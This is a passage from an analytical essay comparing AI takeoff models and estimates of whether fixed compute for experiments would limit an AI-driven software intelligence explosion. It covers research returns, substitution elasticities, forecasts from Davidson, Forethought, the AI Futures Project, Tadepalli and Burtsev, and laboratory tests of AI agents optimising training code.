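Eth and Davidson started from the computer vision figure and others like it. They allowed up to a doubling for improvements made after pretraining, and perhaps another doubling for new abilities that efficiency measures miss, which gave a range of about 1 to 4. Because those improvements came in years when compute was growing, they reduced the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware. Both the increases and the reduction are judgements, and the final range extends well to either side of 1.

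The most recent estimate of r is in Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He argues that the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently chips can run a model of given ability, not how efficiently they can train one. He combines one estimate of growth in running efficiency with three for training efficiency and gets about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

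The second condition for acceleration in Tadepalli's model is that AI systems take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough to keep people from becoming the bottleneck. Based on the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, he found that they probably meet this condition. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. He warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, since he chose the inputs to span the published evidence. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than all the other inputs together.

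An r of 1.07 is just enough for acceleration in this model, which leaves out experiment compute. With a fixed number of experiments and σ = 1, it would be enough only if g were above 0.93, meaning that experiments contributed almost nothing to research.

### Compute was growing too

Erdil and colleagues warn that counting only researchers may credit them with progress that came partly from more compute for experiments. For example, suppose that efficiency triples every year while a laboratory's staff grows 2.3-fold and its experiment compute 3.3-fold. If we count only staff, r is 1.3. If staff and experiments matter equally, research effort has grown about 2.8-fold a year and r is only 1.1. Because g is then 0.5, freezing the supply of experiments halves the benefit of additional labour, and the test value falls to 0.54.

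If better algorithms will let researchers run more experiments on the same compute, they presumably did so in the past too, when compute was also growing. Useful experiments would then have grown about tenfold a year and total research effort about 4.8-fold, which lowers r to 0.7. In this case progress speeds up only if r exceeds 1, so it still would not speed up. Anyone who assumes that algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs must therefore include this effect in the historical data when estimating r.

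The optimist's case is stronger if σ is low and researchers, rather than experiments, were the scarce input in the past. In that case, extra compute contributed little, research effort grew only as fast as the number of researchers, and r is 1.3 after all. Owen's 2024 interviews give this view some support, since researchers said coding and debugging took up most of their time. Even then, progress would accelerate only if experiments that use less compute remained useful, because otherwise experiments would become the scarce input once AI systems supplied the labour.

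### The loop as a chain of responses

Cunningham and colleagues take an approach that doesn't require a formula for how people, AI systems and experiments combine. They divide the loop into steps and ask how strongly each quantity responds to the one before it. The responses are elasticities, so a value of 0.5 means that a 1% rise in one quantity raises the next by 0.5%. Multiplying them gives the strength of the whole loop. Progress accelerates if

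r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

The product of the last two factors is the percentage by which research effort rises when efficiency rises by 1%. When the number of experiments is fixed and σ = 1, this product equals g, so the condition is the same as g × r > 1. The longer version is useful because laboratories could measure each factor without first determining σ.

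Because the factors multiply, one weak response can stop the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues identify several places where this could happen:

- AI systems may remain poor at some parts of research, such as judging which questions are worth pursuing, so progress waits for people.
- Experiments may become scarce as AI labour grows.
- A shortage of inference compute may limit how much work the AI researchers can do.
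- Better models may need more high-quality data or more training compute than the laboratory has.

A loop can also weaken because AI improves only some of the software. Suppose two processes each use half of a system's compute, and AI researchers can speed up only one of them. Even if they cut that process's compute use to zero, the whole system becomes only twice as efficient. Some components are also already close to their limits. A program that uses 50% of its chips' arithmetic capacity can at most double that share. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

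An early test with AI agents fits this pattern. METR asked them to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed, but their returns diminished much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that spending more on current AI agents adds little once the easy gains are gone. The test covered only one task with a small model, and the agents' progress curve comes from a single run.

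The acceleration could also be narrow. AI systems might become very good at improving algorithms, because a computer can check the results, but improve more slowly at work that is harder to judge. Algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate without accelerating AI's effect on the rest of the economy.

### Fifteen per cent needed, nine per cent estimated

Cunningham and colleagues then put rough numbers into their condition. They assume that algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year, and that research effort has too, because both staff and experiment compute have grown about threefold a year. These growth rates make r equal to 1. This estimate includes experiment compute, so it avoids the main objection to estimates that count only researchers.

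They measure capability in ECI points. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. With r = 1, each doubling of efficiency must also double research effort to keep progress from slowing, so each additional ECI point has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

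One estimate of the actual gain uses a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower, had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half, and progress on fixed inputs would slow down.

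The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People often overestimate how much a tool helps them, and even an accurate figure for engineering would overstate the gain in research as a whole, which also depends on experiments. If labour has half the weight in research, making it four times as productive only doubles research effort, and the gain per ECI point is about 4%.

However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, the recent rate would be about 17% per point, above the threshold.

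The table shows how the comparison changes when one input changes and the rest stay the same. The percentages are continuously compounded rates.

| Change | Needed per ECI point | Estimated per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 9% |
| Efficiency grew tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Research effort grew twofold a year | 10% | 9% |
| AI doubled research productivity | 15% | 4% |
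| The fourfold gain came in the last eight points | 15% | 17% |

The growth of efficiency and the recent gain in research productivity are the two inputs that can reverse the result. The tenfold figure is an Epoch AI estimate for the whole process of building a model, including the stages after pretraining, while the 2.5-fold figure covers pretraining at the frontier. If the tenfold figure and the other inputs are right, the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself.

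The growth of research effort is also uncertain, because Cunningham and colleagues left out the compute that laboratories use to run AI researchers, assuming it was still a small part of research spending. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing more than threefold a year and efficiency growth has not also sped up, r is below 1 and the threshold is above 15%.

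Another way to estimate the gain per ECI point shows the role of experiments more clearly. If a laboratory divides its research budget well, the gain is roughly the share it spends on running AI researchers, multiplied by how much each point improves their work. Cunningham and colleagues cite older data suggesting that one point is worth 15–30% more copies of the same AI system. For the gain to reach 15%, a laboratory would therefore have to spend half its research budget on running AI researchers at the higher figure, and all of it at the lower one. No laboratory has published that share. If experiments remain important enough to take most of the budget, as they seemed to at OpenAI in 2024, the share spent on running AI researchers must be less than half.

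## How takeoff models include the bottleneck

Laboratories may one day measure most of these responses, but for now anyone forecasting how long a takeoff would last has to guess them. Forecasters put their guesses into a model, usually a growth law like the one above plus a rule for combining labour with compute, and run it forward. The rule differs between models, but this is hard to see from their headline results because some models let the supply of chips grow and others hold it fixed.

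One way to compare takeoff models is to ask how much faster a laboratory's software would improve if its cognitive labour rose a hundredfold overnight and its chips stayed the same.

If only experiments matter, extra researchers would not make software improve any faster. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes this, partly to keep the mathematics simple. Experiment compute is the only research input in its growth law. If only labour matters, software could improve up to a hundred times as fast. The other models that can estimate this speedup fall somewhere between these extremes.

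### Models in which the supply of chips grows

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published the Full Takeoff Model in 2023 with a report called *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations, according to its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* models the whole economy with three CES functions, for ordinary goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and effective compute, and each depends on the share of tasks that AI can do. The economy invests part of its output in more chips. Hardware research increases the computing power per dollar, and software research increases the effective compute per chip. Training runs therefore grow, AI learns to do more tasks, and both output and research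 speed up.

Davidson measured takeoff from the point where AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy to the point where it could do all of them. His median estimate for its length was 3.6 years, and his median date for full automation was 2045. The length depends heavily on the increase in effective compute AI needs to go from 20% of the tasks to 100%. If it needs 10,000 times as much, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts four years, or two if research speeds that growth up to a hundredfold a year.

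A shortage of experiments can slow software research in this model, but the shortage eases every year as new chips arrive. We can therefore infer little from the 3.6-year figure about a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. The model's original date for full automation is also outdated. *AI Futures Model* (2025), a post by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, reports that compute and algorithms have both advanced faster than Davidson expected. With newer data, his model puts full automation in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

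Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, uses Davidson's idea of a compute gap between partial and full automation. An imaginary planner decides how much the world consumes and how much it invests in chips, hardware research and software research. Software efficiency follows the usual growth law, except that the research input is dollars spent.

This choice removes the bottleneck from software research. A dollar can pay for a researcher's time or for an experiment, and the model does not track which. It therefore cannot represent a laboratory with a lot of labour and few experiments, and it cannot be used to answer the hundredfold question. Users who believe in a bottleneck can lower the exponent on spending so that extra money has less effect, but this weakens the effect of all spending, including spending on experiments.

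Compute is scarce in *GATE* for other reasons:

- The cost of adding chips rises more than quadratically with the speed of the expansion, because factories and specialised equipment take time to build. A new chip factory takes about 1.6 to 2.2 years to start production.
- About 30% of the existing stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.
- Software and hardware efficiency both have upper limits. Progress slows in proportion to the distance left, so when software is halfway to its limit (counting in factors of ten), it improves at half the speed it otherwise would.

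With its median settings, *GATE* puts full automation in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project. But its planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, roughly half of what the world pays its workers. Epoch AI itself finds this result puzzling. The investment is so high largely because automating nearly all work would be enormously valuable, and the planner can foresee that value while real investors cannot.

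Both models are therefore better suited to the years before full automation than to the years after it. The AI Futures Project notes that neither model's creators claim it describes the later period well.

### A model with no new chips

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, Forethought, 2025) covers only that later period. It starts with the scenario from Forethought's earlier interviews, in which AI systems replace a laboratory's researchers and give it 900 times the cognitive labour. The laboratory gets no new chips after that, so any further increase in labour has to come from better software.

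Labour and experiments combine in the Cobb-Douglas form, with σ = 1 and equal weights. In the notation of the previous section, g is 0.5, m is 0.6 and b is 0.25. The returns to research, r, are then 2.4, and the test value g × r is 1.2, just enough for progress to accelerate. Fixed compute halves the test value but does not limit how fast progress can become.

Forethought reached 1.2 through a chain of adjustments:

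1. It started with an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision.
2. It doubled this to 2.8, because better training methods make AI systems more capable as well as cheaper.
3. It raised the figure to 4 for improvements made after pretraining.
4. It reduced it to 3 because experiment compute would no longer grow.
5. It reduced it to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have new, larger scales of hardware on which to look for methods.
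6. It reduced it to 1.2 because software research will probably get harder by 2030.

Steps 4 and 5, which concern compute, together remove more than half of the test value. Without them, the value would be well above 2. The bottleneck therefore has a large effect on this forecast even though σ is 1, but that effect depends on two judgements that someone else could easily make differently.

The model also requires an estimate of how much faster software improves on the first day, and Forethought collected several. The five researchers its interviewers asked about this scenario guessed that overall AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. Forethought assumes that software accounts for half of all progress, so it read this as a tenfold speed-up in software. When the same people estimated each source of improvement separately, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up.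 A simple economic formula gave a 15-fold speed-up.

Forethought chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8. It chose a cautious figure because weaker AI systems would have made many of the easiest improvements by then.

The third major input is how much further software can improve. Forethought assumed that the first AI systems able to do all the research would take about 10²⁸ FLOP to train, while a human brain uses perhaps 10²⁴ over a lifetime of learning. Matching the brain would therefore be a gain of four factors of ten, or two to six allowing for error. Forethought then added four to ten more for improvements on the brain, such as better teaching material and learning methods that a biological brain cannot use. The total is 6 to 16 factors of ten. Forethought calls this part largely guesswork.

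Running the model many times with different settings gave these results:

| Progress, at the recent overall rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

A "year" of progress here includes recent gains from adding compute as well as from better software. Without new chips, three years' progress therefore requires as much software improvement as the industry recently made in six years. Effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, so three years' progress is a thousandfold gain.

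Two changes to the model made little difference to the three-year result. Allowing for the time needed to train each new generation of AI systems left the chance at 57%, and introducing AI researchers gradually over five years instead of all at once gave 59%. But the gradual version raised the chance of ten years' progress in one year from 18% to 32%, probably because it also used more favourable assumptions about the returns to research and the limits of software.

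How much a hundredfold increase in AI research labour speeds up software progress depends on whether the laboratory adds more researchers or makes them think faster. In Forethought's economic formula, a hundred times as many AI researchers make software improve only 4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work and have no extra experiments. If the number of researchers stays the same but each thinks a hundred times as fast, software improves 10 times as fast, because faster thinking causes no duplication. A sceptic would think the second figure too high, because faster thinking does not shorten training runs.

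### Coding labour, experiments and research taste

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research speeds up rapidly over a few years. Its takeoff forecast used a series of milestones, beginning with a "superhuman coder". This is an AI system that gives a laboratory the equivalent of 30 copies of every coder, each as good as the laboratory's best and working 30 times as fast. For each gap between milestones, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need to cross it, then divided that time by how much they expected AI to speed up the work.

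*AI 2027* puts the speed-up at 5 times for a superhuman coder and 417 times for a superhuman researcher, which would also match the best humans at deciding what to investigate. These estimates account for the shortage of experiments through an overall judgement rather than an equation. In the CES formula with equal weights, a 417-fold speed-up is possible only if ρ is above about −0.11. At the manufacturing value of ρ, the maximum speed-up is about 5 times, the same as the *AI 2027* estimate for the coder alone.

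The group replaced this forecast in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which represents experiments explicitly. The model first uses the CES formula to combine coding labour and experiment compute into experiment throughput, the amount of experimental work the laboratory gets done.

The model allows for diminishing returns by raising experiment compute to the power 0.65 and coding labour to the power 0.5, so a hundred times as many coders count as only ten times as much labour. The median value of ρ is about −0.155, which makes σ about 0.87, so coders and experiments are mild complements. METR (2026) describes the group's treatment of labour and compute as similar to Cobb-Douglas. That is fair for moderate changes, but in this version output has a ceiling if only one of the two inputs grows.

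The model then multiplies throughput by research taste:

research effort = taste × throughput

Taste means skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and one at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7. The growth law takes research effort as an input and determines how fast software improves. Better software increases effective compute, which lets AI systems do more of the coding and develop better taste.

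Taste plays the role of q in the earlier formula for the ceiling, where q was how much a well-designed experiment teaches compared with an ordinary one. Taste multiplies throughput, so a laboratory that has reached its limit on experiments can still make faster progress by choosing better ones. The model therefore applies the bottleneck to coding but largely exempts judgement.

The model's 90% range for the pace of progress with unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times today's pace. A ceiling of 20 times is near the middle of that range on a log scale. With that ceiling and the median ρ, a hundred times as much coding labour makes progress only about 2.1 times as fast. If AI systems also chose experiments as well as a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, compared with a median one today, progress would be about 8 times as fast.

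Once AI has automated coding, the forecast depends mainly on how quickly taste improves. The AI Futures Project asks whether improvements in taste alone could make each doubling of AI's contribution to research take less time than the last, which it calls a "taste-only singularity". This happens if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, and it happened in 38% of the simulations with Lifland's settings. With every setting at its median, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, whereas in the *AI 2027* model each took about 30% less time than the one before.

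Nobody has directly measured how quickly AI systems' taste improves, so Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated it from how fast AI systems had moved from ordinary to exceptional human performance in other skills. The model also extends the scale of human taste well beyond any human. If a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7, an AI system three times as far above the median would have a taste of about 50 (3.7 cubed), before the model's limits on taste lower that figure. There may not be experiments that are 50 times as informative as the ones researchers run now.

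A sceptic could add that researchers develop taste by seeing which experiments work. If AI systems learn it the same way, a shortage of experiments would also slow the growth of taste, and multiplying taste by throughput would overestimate progress. But AI systems could also learn from the records of every experiment a laboratory has run, which no human researcher has time to read.

The model also lets the supply of chips grow. With Lifland's settings, it gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows full automation of coding within a year, and a 43% chance that it does so within three years. Superintelligence here means AI that, at nearly every cognitive task, surpasses the best humans by twice as much as the best humans surpass the median professional. In his overall judgement, Lifland raised these figures to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production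 and the wider economy, and partly because a laboratory with vast amounts of labour could turn to research that needs fewer experiments.

That second reason is Davidson's point that substitution becomes easier once people reorganise their work. It may well be right, but it means the forecasters think their own equation overstates the bottleneck.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) simplifies the AI Futures Model and makes its assumptions more conservative. If compute keeps growing at current rates, the median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032. In most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035. Those figures cannot show how much of the increase a laboratory could achieve with its current chips.

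### Leaving experiments out, and adding a delay

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) holds chips fixed but explicitly leaves out the bottleneck on experiments. In the model, compute is used only to run AI researchers. Human labour is the scarce input, because AI still cannot do some research tasks, and doing more of the others cannot make up for them.

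Tadepalli sets σ between research tasks at 0.61, following *GATE*. If AI can do half of the tasks, and AI and human researchers start out supplying equal amounts of labour, a hundredfold increase in AI labour raises research output only 2.7-fold, and an unlimited increase would raise it 3-fold. If AI can do every task, the hundredfold increase raises output about 50-fold, or almost 100-fold if AI was already supplying nearly all the labour. The pace of progress rises by the same factor as output unless researchers duplicate each other's work.

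In this model, AI soon takes over the tasks it cannot yet do. Tadepalli estimates that each time the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles, they take over about 60% of the remaining human work. A low σ therefore does little to prevent an explosion in his results, and learning σ's true value would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about whether one occurs.

That figure has little bearing on the compute-bottleneck argument, because σ here describes how well research tasks can replace one another. The argument is about experiments, which AI cannot take over because they have to run on chips. If Tadepalli's model included experiments as a fixed input that nothing could replace well, they would remain a limit however capable AI became. His finding that explosions occur in 49% of simulations therefore assumes that experiments are not a bottleneck.

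*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) adds the delay between an improvement and its effect on later research, which most of these models leave out or treat only roughly. A better method is of limited use to the research loop until the laboratory has tested it, trained a model with it and put that model to work. Burtsev sets this delay at half a year for illustration.

His condition for acceleration is

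(gain × share that survives) / (rate at which progress gets harder) > 1

A more capable AI system could raise research productivity, but human review, testing and other bottlenecks can keep part of that gain from reaching the next system. A shortage of experiments could reduce the share that gets through. If the gain is 1.6 times the rate at which progress gets harder, and 75% of it reaches the next system, the product is 1.2 and improvements build on one another. If AI systems produce so many ideas that limited testing lets only half of the gain through, the product is 0.8 and the process dies down.

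The delay doesn't affect whether this condition holds, but it limits how fast the acceleration can build up. If the result is 1.5 and the delay is half a year, the extra capability from an improvement takes at least ten months to double, however productive the researchers are. If the result is 3, it takes at least four months. To accelerate faster, a laboratory must shorten its development cycle, which is difficult when training runs are long.

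In Burtsev's model, getting from general human-level AI to superintelligence takes 72 years with no feedback, 53 years with the weakest feedback he tried, and less than six months with the strongest. He chose these strengths to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, and no data yet show which is realistic.

He treats the supply of chips separately, as a limit on which systems can be deployed. In one example, superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as human-level AI, and available compute grows by about 28% a year. If human-level AI arrives when the world has twice the compute it needs, there is enough for superintelligence about 16 years later, although the software would have been ready in about 12. The chip supply delays superintelligence in this example without weakening the research loop. According to the compute-bottleneck argument, a limited supply would weaken the loop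 as well.

### The same hundredfold increase in each model

The table lists each model's result for the hundredfold question and the published settings that produce it. The results show the immediate effect, before better software feeds back into research.

| Model | Labour and experiments | Other settings | Pace with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Experiments only | None needed | 1 |
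| AI Futures Model, more coders | σ = 0.87 | Exponent of 0.5 on coding labour | 2.1 (1.2–3.3) |
| AI Futures Model, more coders and top human taste | σ = 0.87 | Top taste is worth 3.7 | 8 |
| Forethought, more researchers | σ = 1 | Weight of 0.5 on labour, exponent of 0.6 for duplicated work | 4 |
| Forethought, faster researchers | σ = 1 | Weight of 0.5 on labour | 10 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, half of tasks automated | Labour only | σ = 0.61 between tasks | up to 2.7 |
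| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, all tasks automated | Labour only | σ has no effect | up to 50 |

The range for the AI Futures Model comes from ceilings of 2 and 201, with ρ kept at its median. In the two rows for Tadepalli's model, only AI labour is multiplied, and it starts out equal to human labour. The result for the Full Takeoff Model depends on how much of the research AI can do at the time, so there is no single value. *GATE* and Burtsev's model do not separate labour from experiments.

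In models that include both labour and compute, a hundred times the labour speeds up progress by a factor of about 2 to 10. Forecasters with quite different expectations about takeoff therefore roughly agree that progress would increase far less than labour. They disagree mostly about what happens next, when better software has increased the supply of labour again and further additions may have less effect.

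The agreement between Davidson and the AI Futures Project is weaker evidence than it looks, because they drew on some of the same surveys and discussed each other's work, and neither has data from a laboratory that received a sudden increase in labour. They also categorise the benefits of AI differently, so part of what the AI Futures Project counts as better research taste would count as more labour in the Forethought model.

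### How far the bottleneck alone moves a forecast

When the AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* model, its forecast for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031, with both models at their median settings. The group estimated that about one of the five added years came from including experiment compute as an input to research, about two from expecting AI to speed up research less before the superhuman coder arrives, and the rest from slower growth in chips and staff and from other revised settings.

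A one-year delay is modest, but this forecast covers a period when human researchers still do much of the work and the supply of chips is still growing. A bottleneck should matter much more after full automation, when labour is abundant and the supply of chips is fixed.

The Forethought model describes that situation, and its equations are simple enough to rerun with a different ρ. The runs in the table keep every other setting at its median and start with 900 times today's labour. The last column shows the laboratory's progress in the first year, measured in years of AI progress at the recent overall rate.

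| ρ | σ | Initial speed-up in software | Progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 7.7 | 4.3 years |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 4.0 | 1.2 years |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.6 | 0.8 years |

Moving ρ from 0 to −0.2, the full range Davidson considers most likely, removes nearly three-quarters of the first year's progress. In multiplicative terms, about half of the drop comes from the smaller initial speed-up, and the rest comes from how doubling times change afterwards. At ρ = 0, each doubling of software efficiency at first takes about 3% less time than the one before, whereas at ρ = −0.2 it takes about 9% more, and the slowdown gets worse as labour becomes more abundant. Progress at ρ = −0.2 never accelerates after the initial speed-up, because the initial 900-fold increase in labour has already achieved most of what labour can do without more experiments.

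At ρ = −0.2, software alone would still advance AI slightly faster than software and new chips together have recently. That would be remarkable progress without new chips, but few people would call it an explosion.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of ρ. Forethought had already lowered its estimate of the returns to research from 4 to 1.7 because compute would stop growing, so using a negative ρ as well partly double-counts the limit on compute. If that reduction was unnecessary, progress could accelerate for a while even at ρ = −0.2. The calculation also assumes that better algorithms never reduce the compute a useful experiment needs. If they do, the supply of experiments grows as the software improves, and ρ matters much less.

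## How much more research fixed compute could yield

Most of these models assume that a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips also has a fixed supply of experiments. Davidson replies in the Forethought note that more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. That would make acceleration much easier to sustain, but only if efficiency keeps improving, because a one-time gain raises the maximum speed of progress only once.

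The number of useful experiments a laboratory can run in a month is

(chip-hours available × share that goes to informative runs) / chip-hours per run

Without new chips, the chip-hours available cannot grow. Researchers can get more from them by avoiding uninformative runs, but only until every run is informative. They might be able to keep reducing the chip-hours each run needs for a long time.

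### Gains that run out

Chips in a training run rarely do all the arithmetic they could, because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Better code reduces this waiting, and AI systems have become very good at writing it. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

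A laboratory could not expect to speed up its own training 52-fold in this way. If Mythos Preview's version did the same calculations as the original, the original used less than 2% of the chips' capacity. In Cunningham and colleagues' example the figure is 50%, which leaves room only for a doubling. So the test is a good measure of Claude's skill at optimising code but a poor guide to how much waste remains in a laboratory's code. It also leaves out the harder parts of research, because Anthropic sets the goal in advance, Claude can time each attempt on a small model, and nobody has to find out whether a change would improve a much larger one.

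The NanoGPT speedrun is closer to what a laboratory faces, because its entrants start from code that others have already improved many times. As of April 2026, METR (2026) credited AI agents with four recent contributions to the speedrun. But gains come slowly once the obvious waste is gone, as METR found when it tested agents on the same task.

A laboratory can also waste less compute by stopping poor runs early. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI researchers could watch every experiment constantly and end it as soon as the important results are in. They don't estimate the saving. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of trial runs fail and that researchers can recognise and stop each failure a fifth of the way through. Then 100 trials use as much compute as 36 full runs, so the same chips can run about 2.8 times as many trials. Even if researchers recognised failures instantly, they would still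 have to finish the successful 20%, so the gain could not exceed fivefold. Stopping early would also discard any method that starts slowly and overtakes its rivals later.

Bugs waste compute by crashing runs or making their results misleading. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally have taken people two to three days. Anthropic also estimates that automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot service. If bugs were ruining a fifth of a laboratory's experimental runs and a similar review caught a third of those bugs, the laboratory would gain about 8% more useful runs. Catching every bug would give it 25% more. Cunningham and colleagues report that current models solve few of the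 complex debugging problems in developers' tests, so catching every bug is still some way off.

Choosing better experiments could save more compute. Anthropic looked at 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked various Claude models what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. It preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's best model 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The figures show that newer models choose better than older ones, but not that they choose better than researchers in general, because Anthropic picked moments when people had room to do better.

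Nobody has converted this improvement into chip-hours. If one experiment in ten now leads to an improvement, choosing experiments perfectly would make the same chips ten times as productive, which is the most that better choices could achieve at that success rate. Choosing better might also keep the success rate from falling as ideas get harder to find, which would make the benefit last longer.

Researchers' guesses suggest that laboratories could get much more research from the compute they have. Forethought reports that *AI 2027* asked AI researchers how much slower their progress would be with a tenth of their compute, and they guessed 40%. At that rate, ten times as many researchers sharing the same chips would make six times as much progress, if they never duplicated each other's work. The CES formula with equal weights gives only 3.2 times, even at σ = 1. The researchers' guess may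 be too optimistic, however, because someone who imagines losing most of their own compute can still count on results from colleagues who keep theirs. The guess is also about a single tenfold cut, and a second one would probably slow progress more because the easy savings would be gone.

### Gains that can continue

Better algorithms reduce the number of calculations a run needs, and that reduction has no obvious limit. The training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, so chips that could run one such experiment in 2019 could run 700 in 2026 without any upgrade.

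The 700-fold figure probably overstates how much of the gain can be sustained. At the 1.5-fold a year that Gundlach's team estimated for small-scale training, the gain over the same period would have been only 17-fold. The difference may be partly because training time also falls when code uses the chips better, a gain that a laboratory can't repeat indefinitely. The people who achieved the 700-fold gain also had a growing supply of compute, so it doesn't show how fast efficiency would improve if compute were fixed.

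A laboratory can also test ideas in smaller models, and how much this helps depends on how well small runs predict large ones. Suppose that it has enough compute for 100 large experiments a month and that one idea in 100 works. If it tests every idea at large scale, it finds one good idea a month. If a small run uses a hundredth of the compute, the laboratory could instead use half its compute to screen 5,000 ideas and the other half to test the best 50 at large scale. With perfect screening, it finds 50 good ideas a month. If half of the ideas that pass the screening fail at large scale, it finds 25. If small runs predict nothing, it finds one every two months, half the rate without screening.

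AI researchers could improve the screening by analysing each result in depth and comparing it with everything the laboratory already knows, as Eth and Davidson propose. But once the screening is perfect, the 50 large tests would limit progress. To get more research from the same compute, the laboratory would have to make those tests smaller too, or test several ideas in each.

Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between what the weak model achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97%, using about $18,000 of compute. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases.

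Finally, Davidson replies that laboratories may be able to avoid large experiments. In the Forethought note, he suggests that AI could improve by several routes, such as better scaffolding or better data, each with its own value of ρ. A laboratory would pick the route where compute was the least severe bottleneck, so the argument for a bottleneck has to hold for every route.

Some of these routes have produced large gains. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis of improvements made after pretraining, including fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding. In particular kinds of task, a single improvement often helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase. But a gain in one kind of task may not make AI systems better at research. Forethought warns that returns may diminish strongly when the underlying model stays the same, and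 it raised its estimate of the returns to research by less than half to account for all such improvements. Fine-tuning can also take a lot of compute. The Olmo 3 team needed a great many trials for its later training stages.

Switching routes therefore only delays a compute bottleneck, unless at least one route can keep producing gains for a long time without large experiments. If scaffolding made AI systems ten times as useful and then stopped helping, the laboratory would have to turn to a route that depended more on compute. Eth and Davidson raise the more radical possibility that AI researchers could abandon machine learning and design their successors explicitly, without training. Nobody has shown that such a system could match today's models.

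Data is perhaps the most promising route. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between filtering the text used in pretraining, which seems to give a one-time boost, and producing data for later training, which could keep yielding gains. Much of that later data consists of tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. AI systems could help design many such tasks.

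Developers now get much of their best data from people, for example by paying experts to demonstrate their work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that this source would run out once AI surpasses human experts, and that progress would then slow. It argues that progress would not stop, because reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, can already produce data of superhuman quality. But those trials also run on chips, so a laboratory that makes up for a shortage of data this way needs more compute.

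### Sharing the chips with AI researchers

AI systems that do research run on the same chips as experiments, so running more of them leaves less compute for experiments. Suppose a laboratory's researchers are all human today and it uses all its research chips for experiments. AI systems then take over the research. If they used every chip, they would supply M times today's cognitive labour but could run no experiments. If they use a share x of the chips, labour is xM times today's level and experiments fall to 1 − x of today's level.

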